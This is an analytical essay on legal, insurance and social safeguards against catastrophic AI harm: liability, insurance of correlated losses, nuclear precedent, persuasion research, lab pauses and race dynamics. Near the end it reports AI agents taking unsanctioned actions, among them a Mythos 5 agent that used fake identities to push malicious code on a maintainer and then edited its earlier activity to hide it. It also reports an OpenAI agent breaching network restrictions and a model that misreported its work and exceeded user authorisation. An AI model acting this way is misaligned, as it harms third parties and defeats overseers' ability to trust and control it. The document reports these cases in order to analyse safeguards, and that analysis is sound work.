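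This argument is more persuasive about discovering precautions than about estimating risk. To require the $300 million precaution, a regulator only needs to conclude that it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion loss by more than 0.03 percentage points. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the total risk is 0.1% or 1%, but the jury does, because the award would be ten times as large at 1%. Regulation therefore seems better for costly precautions that experts already understand, and liability for those that only the developer could find.

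Weil accepts that liability leaves gaps, including another form of the judgment-proof problem. A foreign developer may be rich but keep few assets in the country where it does harm, so the victims' courts have little to seize. A treaty could require countries to enforce one another's judgments, though he suspects the United States and China would not agree to one.

### Making the other developers pay

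Another approach is to increase the money available to victims. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025), then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when one frontier company causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman modelled the idea on the state associations that make insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

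Suppose five developers have $50 billion each, so together they could pay $250 billion. By Friedman's figures, that would cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina ($125 billion) but less than 2% of what COVID-19 cost the United States ($16 trillion).

Sharing liability also gives each company a reason to watch the others. Suppose one of the five has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion in harm, and could halve that chance by spending $60 million. The precaution would save the company only $25 million, so it would not take it on its own. With shared liability, the precaution would also save the other four $75 million between them. They could pay part of the cost, or insist on the precaution as a condition of working together. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices, hire outside auditors and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. At present, each company has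 little reason to develop such tools for its rivals.

The fund is still too small for the $1 trillion catastrophe. Halving that risk would cost $300 million but save the five companies only $125 million in total, so they wouldn't pay for it even if they acted as one. It would take twelve companies of that size for the savings to match the cost.

Companies may also find it harder to cooperate than the arithmetic alone implies. Each would prefer the others to do the monitoring, and none will want to show a rival how it trains its models. Competitors can also use agreements with one another to keep prices up or newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under US antitrust law but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt, and such an exemption would need limits.

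Dividing the cost among developers is also difficult. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these mostly measure how big a company is. A large, careful developer would owe more than a small, reckless one, and neither could reduce its share much by testing its models better.

Friedman argues that a company that caused harm would have as much to lose as it does now, because its rivals would pay nothing until it had spent all its own money. This is his main answer to the objection that companies will be less careful if their rivals pay for their mistakes. He also considers letting rivals pay sooner in some cases, for example to save a company on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. This exception would be a mistake, because nearly every frontier developer could claim to be close to one.

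A catastrophe could also ruin the careful companies along with the careless one. The survivors would be those outside the scheme, which might include foreign developers and companies too small to count as frontier developers. The scheme also takes effect only after a court finds somebody liable, so the difficulties of proving negligence remain.

Friedman says lawmakers could combine shared liability with other reforms, and doing so would fill one gap in Weil's proposal. If the other four developers had to pay whatever part of a punitive award the first could not, the $95 billion award would become collectable, and the fund could cover awards for near misses as rare as one in about 260 years. But careful companies would then be paying a penalty for a near miss at a rival they don't control, which is much harder to justify than asking them to help compensate real victims.

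## What private insurance will and will not cover

A developer that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe might buy insurance against it, if an insurer were willing to offer cover. An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer losses. It keeps what it doesn't pay out, so it has a reason to prevent accidents, for example by requiring customers to take precautions as a condition of cover.

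Insurers have sometimes made new technology safer. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity. Later, the Closed Claims Project pooled data on medical malpractice claims and used it to improve practice, which helped reduce deaths sharply. In both cases, insurers could learn from many separate accidents. An AI failure could instead produce thousands of claims at once, before anyone had a chance to learn from them.

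### The arithmetic of correlated loss

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It should expect 100 claims, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that figure, is

$$\$1\text{ million} \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx \$10\text{ million}.$$

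An insurer with $150 million would almost never run out of money.

Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same model, and that the only danger is a fault in it that would hit all of them. The expected cost is still $100 million, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. The $150 million would then cover 1.5% of the claims.

The insurer could hold $10 billion in reserve, but investors would want to be paid for leaving it there. If they required 5% a year more than they could earn safely elsewhere, the reserve would cost nearly $500 million a year. Each customer would have to pay nearly $60,000 for a policy with an expected claim of $10,000, and many would refuse.

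Real losses fall between these extremes. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one policy's cost and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two policies, the standard deviation for $n$ policies is

$$s\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

Here $s$ is about $99,500. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the spread of total claims from $10 million to about $100 million, as large as the expected cost. Selling more policies barely helps, because once $n$ is large the spread grows almost as fast as the premiums.

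An insurer could choose customers who rely on different models, but Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but a reinsurer that accepts the same risk from many insurers has the same problem on a larger scale.

### What ordinary policies cover

Most businesses have only "silent" cover for AI, meaning that their ordinary policies neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude losses caused by AI. The table shows how those policies and the newer specialist ones might respond. It draws on Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), National Law Review, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

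| Policy | AI losses it might cover | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury or property damage caused by AI in a physical product | New exclusions for generative AI |
| Technology errors and omissions | An agent's bad advice, software bug or unauthorised transaction | Disputes over what counts as a professional service |
| Cyber | A hack that exposes private data, or an attack that corrupts a model's training data | A model's own mistakes |
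| Specialist AI | Errors by a named model | Models not listed in the policy, or systems the customer can't explain |

The exclusions come mainly from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard forms that many US insurers use. Three of its optional forms for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under cover for products and completed work (National Law Review).

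The words "arising out of" can make an exclusion very broad, because the insurer may not have to show that AI was the only cause. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion in several specialist lines, which may apply to almost any use or failure of AI. Since many office programs now contain AI, a customer could lose cover for an accident in which AI played a minor part.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies with regulators across 49 states, according to a review that Bloomberg Law cites. The review counted forms, not the policies that contain them, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG has the option to use the Verisk forms, but a spokesman said it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The filings show that insurers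 want to be able to exclude AI, but they reveal much less about how many customers have lost cover.

Competition may also slow the spread of these exclusions. Some insurers will prefer to charge for the risk and win customers from those that refuse to cover it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

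For a catastrophe, insurers' new AI exclusions matter less than older policy terms. Trout considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single error, however many people sue over it. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a power grid would probably be uninsured even if every insurer withdrew its AI exclusions.

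### Specialist cover and Anthropic's warning

Specialist policies are small compared with the largest developers' possible liabilities. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A year later, the chief executive of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told the *Wall Street Journal* that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times.

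Anthropic gave its investors a similar warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its first public share sale, filed on 26 October. It said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* also quotes the filing's summary of risks, where Anthropic said that its contractual protections and insurance "may be insufficient".

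Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong, and long lists are common, as a finance professor points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's warning is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about the insurance market, because the company has presumably tried to buy cover and its account matches what insurers and brokers say.

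### The underwriting study and its critics

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to describe the problem. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, led the work. The paper's co-authors include people from insurers, the broker Aon, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily agree with every claim.

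Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have taken on a fast-growing risk without charging for it. The estimate usually cited is that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to the AIUC study, and Hindustan Times to Aon. These may not be independent estimates, since three of the study's authors work for Aon.

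They also cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The contrast is suggestive, but the surveys asked different people different questions, and a company can manage a chatbot adequately without having a mature system for agents.

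Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output. Insurers have survived direct damage on this scale. It is less than Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion, and about 9% of the $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout gives for US property and casualty insurers. The estimate of trillions assumes a worst case in which the disaster sets off an economic slowdown and insurers make it worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. Trout and colleagues point to the aftermath of September 11, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. This precedent makes a withdrawal plausible, but not necessarily one that costs thirty times the direct damage.

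Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has measured and managed the risk, but his company sells that service and so has a financial interest in the claim. Insurers risk losing customers when they use exclusions, so their filings give some independent support to the claim that AI risk is underpriced, but there is no comparable support for the claimed size of the worst case.

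Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer individual companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they share data on incidents, agree on definitions and model correlated losses. Because agents change too quickly for past claims to be a good guide to prices, the researchers would have underwriters test the systems directly. Insurers already often price AI policies by simulating how frequently a system makes mistakes, which gives the customer something close to a safety audit. For the largest risks, such as biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure, they recommend other arrangements, including government support and an insurer owned by the developers.

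### When insurers make their customers safer

An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm, which it could afford to pay. A precaution that halves that chance saves it $10 million a year in expected losses. If the developer buys full insurance at a fixed price, the precaution saves it nothing. If the insurer cuts the premium by $10 million when the developer takes the precaution, the developer has the same incentive as it did without insurance.

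In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who works at AIUC but did this research without its funding, asks when insurance makes companies more careful than they would be without it. He argues that the company must first have a reason to take too little care when uninsured, such as being unable to pay for the harm, racing its competitors, overconfidence, or expecting a government rescue. The insurer must then be able and willing to correct the problem, which depends on the customer, the risk, the kind of insurer and how insurers compete.

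Insurers often fail at this. Critics have found cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information that might help a plaintiff. A developer that dislikes one insurer's safety conditions can look for a less strict insurer.

Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties. When a product hurts customers, they already punish the company by buying from someone else, but a stranger whose hospital loses power can't do that. Executives also tend to neglect disasters they have never seen, while insurers have to price the risk of them.

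He therefore recommends requiring insurance only against catastrophes, not the routine mistakes that existing policies mostly cover. One specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers, so they couldn't shop around for weaker conditions. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could otherwise meet the requirement by paying premiums to itself.

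This proposal would give one insurer great power over the AI industry and make the developers its owners. They would want the insurer to stop reckless members from costing them money, but they might also agree to low standards for everyone or make it hard for new competitors to enter. A regulator would have to oversee the insurer, which would require some of the public expertise that private insurance was supposed to replace.

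### The $20 billion test

Insurance would add most to victims' compensation if developers couldn't pay the damages themselves. To test whether they could, Trout asks if they would survive a $20 billion judgment. He chose that amount because it is about the most coverage any one company can buy. The largest property and casualty policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

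Using finances from mid-2025, he found it extremely unlikely that $20 billion would ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was less sure about start-ups, among which he included Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has also committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, mostly for computing, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months. If its revenue stopped completely and it paid that year's commitments, it would have

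$$\$131.8\text{ billion} - \$69.8\text{ billion} = \$62\text{ billion}$$

left, three times the test. That was before the share sale. Anthropic (2026) sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, worth another $79 billion before fees.

Insurance adds little to what victims could collect from the richest developers. It could add much more to what they could collect from a small developer, as Trout also concludes. The stronger reason to insure large developers is that an outside insurer would inspect them and set premiums based on the risks it found.

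Even that works only up to the limit of the policy. Take the developer from the previous section, which has $50 billion and could halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by spending $300 million. Without insurance, this would save it $25 million a year in expected losses. A $20 billion policy priced exactly to this risk would cost $20 million a year, and the precaution would cut the premium to $10 million. The developer's total saving would rise to $35 million, still too little to justify spending $300 million. The insurer has no financial reason to insist on the precaution either, because the policy caps its own loss at $20 billion.

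### The state as insurer of last resort

Some industry officials want the US government to cover liabilities that private insurers can't. In a sense it already does, because governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to take precautions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for this implicit protection.

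Anyone training a model above a threshold of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Suppose the developer above trains one such model a year and the government agrees that the risk is 0.1%. An accurate fee would be $1 billion, and halving the risk would cut the fee by $500 million, so the developer would buy the $300 million precaution. The fee works where liability doesn't because the developer pays while it still has the money. The fee could even apply to a risk of human extinction, although the government couldn't compensate anybody for that, so it would really be a tax.

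Trout's proposal depends on estimating the risk. Trout would survey experts inside and outside the companies using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would want to report low risks, so the government could ignore a company's own estimate when setting its fee. The government would also need to punish collusion.

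The method rewards experts for honest estimates, but honest experts can all make the same mistake. If they underestimate the 0.1% risk as 0.01%, the precaution saves the developer only $50 million in fees, and the developer refuses it. Because no such catastrophe has happened yet, nobody could use one to discover the error.

The fee also has to depend on what each developer does. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Two developers with the same adjusted computing power would pay the same fee, so the more careful one would get no discount. He mentions individual fees, which would avoid this problem, but setting them through the survey would require detailed knowledge of each company's precautions.

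He would spend some of the proceeds on safety research through quadratic financing, in which the government adds more money to projects with more contributors. In the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has enough reason to fund.

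### What the nuclear scheme shows

The nearest American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from very large liabilities, and insurers would not sell enough coverage. Congress required operators to buy the insurance that was available, promised government money for damages beyond it, and capped total liability.

The scheme now has two layers. Operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor. Together the layers provide roughly $16 billion, and liability is capped at that amount. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but they are not guaranteed full payment. In return for the cap, operators give up the defence that they were not at fault if regulators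 class the accident as extraordinary.

The second layer resembles the proposal to make frontier developers share one another's unpaid liabilities. Such a pool can weaken incentives to prevent accidents, because the operator that causes one owes the same contribution per reactor as the operators that did nothing wrong. If an accident does $100 billion of damage, the industry pays 16% and victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

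The government's own fees did little to correct this. Trout notes that the fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down. An AI developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic may still have the model, and no US federal agency licenses frontier AI. The same cap would therefore create more moral hazard in AI than in nuclear power, unless Congress also created a regulator or charged risk-based fees.

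Trout wants any AI programme to expire or to shift responsibility gradually to private companies, and he cites Price-Anderson as a model. As the number of reactors grew, operators' contributions did replace the government's guarantee for large commercial reactors. But the cap on liability, which Congress first approved for ten years, is still in force, and in 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

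## Norms, reputation and other social safeguards

Dangerous conduct is rare partly because of courts, regulators and insurers. Some of it also never happens because it is too difficult, because somebody refuses to help, or because people care what others think of them.

One social safeguard is the skill and effort that harmful acts require. Forging a business letter in a foreign language once required knowing the language, and forging ten thousand also took a lot of time. A language model can weaken this barrier, which nobody designed and no law maintains, by supplying some of the skill and nearly all of the effort.

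Gatekeepers are people whose approval or supplies someone else needs, such as a journal editor, a chemical supplier or the person who approves changes to an open-source program. They protect others by checking requests and refusing the bad ones. AI lets people send gatekeepers many more requests, and more plausible ones, though gatekeepers can also use AI to check them.

Reputation and public scrutiny restrain companies because customers, employees and voters can punish conduct they dislike. This works only if the public learns about the conduct and judges it sensibly. AI could distort that judgement if it becomes very good at persuasion.

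Companies also make public commitments, such as a promise not to release a model that fails a safety test. Breaking a promise is embarrassing, so making one can discourage carelessness even when no court would enforce it. But an AI developer that keeps such a promise can lose business to competitors.

### When submissions become cheap

For almost seven years, the small team behind curl, a free program that transfers data, paid people who reported security flaws in it. The team stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, blamed "never-ending slop submissions", meaning worthless AI-generated reports, which he said took "a serious mental toll" (LWN's *Stenberg*). Seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours, and 20 since the start of the year. Some described real bugs, but none identified a security vulnerability, according to ITPro.

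The economics are simple. If $b$ is the reward, $p$ is the chance of getting it and $c$ is the cost of writing a report, someone who only wants money will send the report when

$$pb > c.$$

Suppose the reward is $1,000. If a report takes ten hours that the sender values at $30 each, sending it is worthwhile only if the chance of a reward is above 30%. If a chatbot cuts the cost of a report to $1, any chance above one in 1,000 is enough. The team still has to check every report.

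Curl kept accepting bug reports but stopped paying for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. This removes the incentive to submit guesses, but honest researchers lose their payment too. It also doesn't deter attackers, who expect to profit in other ways.

AI has also helped curl. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report relayed by mjtsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The main problem was people who didn't check what a chatbot had written. A large company's security team could easily handle 20 reports in a month, so curl's experience is evidence about small teams, not about gatekeepers in general. But small teams maintain much of the software that large companies use.

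### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a gatekeeper directly while AISI was testing seven models on cyberattack exercises. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

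In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

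Attackers working without AI spent more than two years winning a maintainer's trust under a false name so they could plant a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems. An engineer exposed them in 2024. The activity that AISI found lasted about three days and was much cruder, so it doesn't show that a model can match a patient human team. But an attacker who needs days instead of years can make many more attempts.

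That matters even if reviewers are very good. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of malicious changes. An attacker who can manage only one attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attacker tries 100 projects with equally careful reviewers, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

In practice, reviewers who heard about one attempt would be more suspicious of the next, so the true figure would be lower.

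AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. It also urged caution about its findings. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional. These runs can't be used to estimate how often a commercially available model would behave this way.

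### Whether AI can out-argue people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the persuasion study that bears most directly on public judgement. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

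The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
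| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

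The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. For public scrutiny, this is more worrying than the size of the AI's lead, because people who can't spot false claims are poor judges of whether a company has been reckless. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that control the models could decide which positions the models argue for. When a developer is accused of carelessness, people may ask about the accusation using a chatbot that the developer owns.

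In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no detectable remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

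The study doesn't show that AI can sway a whole population. Its participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and a political campaign can't pay every voter to listen. Holding the same conversation with a million voters would take more than 230,000 hours of their time. The shift of 1.9 points was on an opinion scale and doesn't mean 1.9% of the vote, which the study didn't measure. Opposing campaigns could also use the same models. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

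### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known commitment of this kind is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each would require. The company committed to pausing development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the precautions were ready.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the promise had never been as firm as it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to relax its precautions if a competitor was reaching the same level without equivalent ones. But many people had thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

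Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal safety legislation had made little progress. Some of the strictest precautions, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

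The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. The new policy keeps the company's existing precautions and adds regular risk reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress. They agree with the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow.

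The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. That is the company's own assessment, but outsiders can check that eleven companies adopted similar policies. California, New York and the European Union later made parts of the approach compulsory.

### The pauses that followed

Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading developers, have paused some work without having promised to. Anthropic said in August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and temporarily halted training, testing and other operation of its most capable models wherever they used outside tools,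 according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

About a week later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but it sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond what users had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training halt. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

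So a company can pause without a formal pledge. In April Anthropic (2026) had amended its new policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it thought fit. But these pauses are a weak test of whether a company would hold back a model that was too dangerous while competitors carried on, which was the purpose of the old promise. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it hopes to build later models on the shelved model's base. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so there was a commercial reason to pause as well as a safety one.

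OpenAI was under legal and political pressure as well as social pressure when it shelved the model. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June (Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*). The government had also shown that it could impose a pause. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026).

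### Why a careful company may still race

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a new model for safety work or release it now. The numbers show how much each company values the result, with company A's value first.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like mutual delay best. But if B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 2 by releasing, so A's decision depends on what it expects B to do. If $q$ is the probability that B delays, delaying is worth $4q$ to A and releasing is worth $3q + 2(1-q)$. A should delay only if

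$$4q > q + 2, \qquad q > \frac{2}{3}.$$

Two companies that both want to be careful may therefore race because neither is confident enough that the other will delay. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Coordinating on delay gets harder with more companies if a single release spoils the delay for everyone else. With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to delay, the chance that all five do is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds that A needs.

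Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which releasing alone is better than mutual delay. If releasing alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, A and B would each do better to release whatever the other did, but both would end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual delay.

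The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, reliable information that the other company is delaying is enough to make a company delay too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company with that information does better by releasing, so somebody has to penalise release. In this example, a penalty of more than 1 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and one of more than 2 makes delay the better choice whatever the rival does.

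Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic says it will adopt some stronger precautions if its competitors do, which is what a company in a stag hunt would say. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, because it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

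On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

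The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a pause. Their request makes sense if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. Tools that let each company check whether the others had slowed down would provide that confidence.

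Employees are useful critics because they can see work that the public can't, and their companies would struggle to replace them. But signing this letter required little sacrifice, since several of their bosses signed it too and nobody had to stop work on a model. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse to take part in a race.

Two months later, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord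 as voluntary. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of the measures later becoming law.

The accord could make accidents less likely if the companies follow it, but it does less to address the race between developers. None of its four layers requires a company to delay a model. The auditors report to the company's own board committee, and the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Rivals would therefore learn little about whether a company had been careful. No Chinese developer signed, so even if the signatories trusted each other completely, some of their competitors would remain outside the accord.

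In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised outside testing in the Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Three years later, the same four companies were promising independent evaluation again, which suggests that the earlier promise was not enough.

### When social pressure works

Social pressure on a company works when people can see the conduct, someone can object in time, and restraint doesn't cost too much. How much is too much depends partly on visibility, because a company discounts possible damage to its reputation by the chance of exposure, much as an offender discounts the threat of punishment by the chance of being caught. With a 10% chance of exposure, a $200 million gain from taking a risk outweighs any reputational loss below $2 billion. If exposure is certain, a loss of just over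 $200 million is enough to deter the company.

Social safeguards work only when outsiders can see what a company is doing, and much of the riskiest work is hidden from them. They can't watch a company test an unreleased model, so they depend on the company or its staff to tell them about it. Published audit results and legal protection for employees who report dangers would help. Government secrecy makes the problem worse. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish the voluntary framework under which it reviews new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't rely on "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

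The maintainer succeeded because the proposed code couldn't take effect until he or she approved it, which left time to be suspicious. AISI's own staff, by contrast, didn't notice the agents' activity until its last day, when an alarm picked up unusual traffic. Someone who must approve an action beforehand is much more useful against a catastrophe than someone who hears about it afterwards and can only criticize it.

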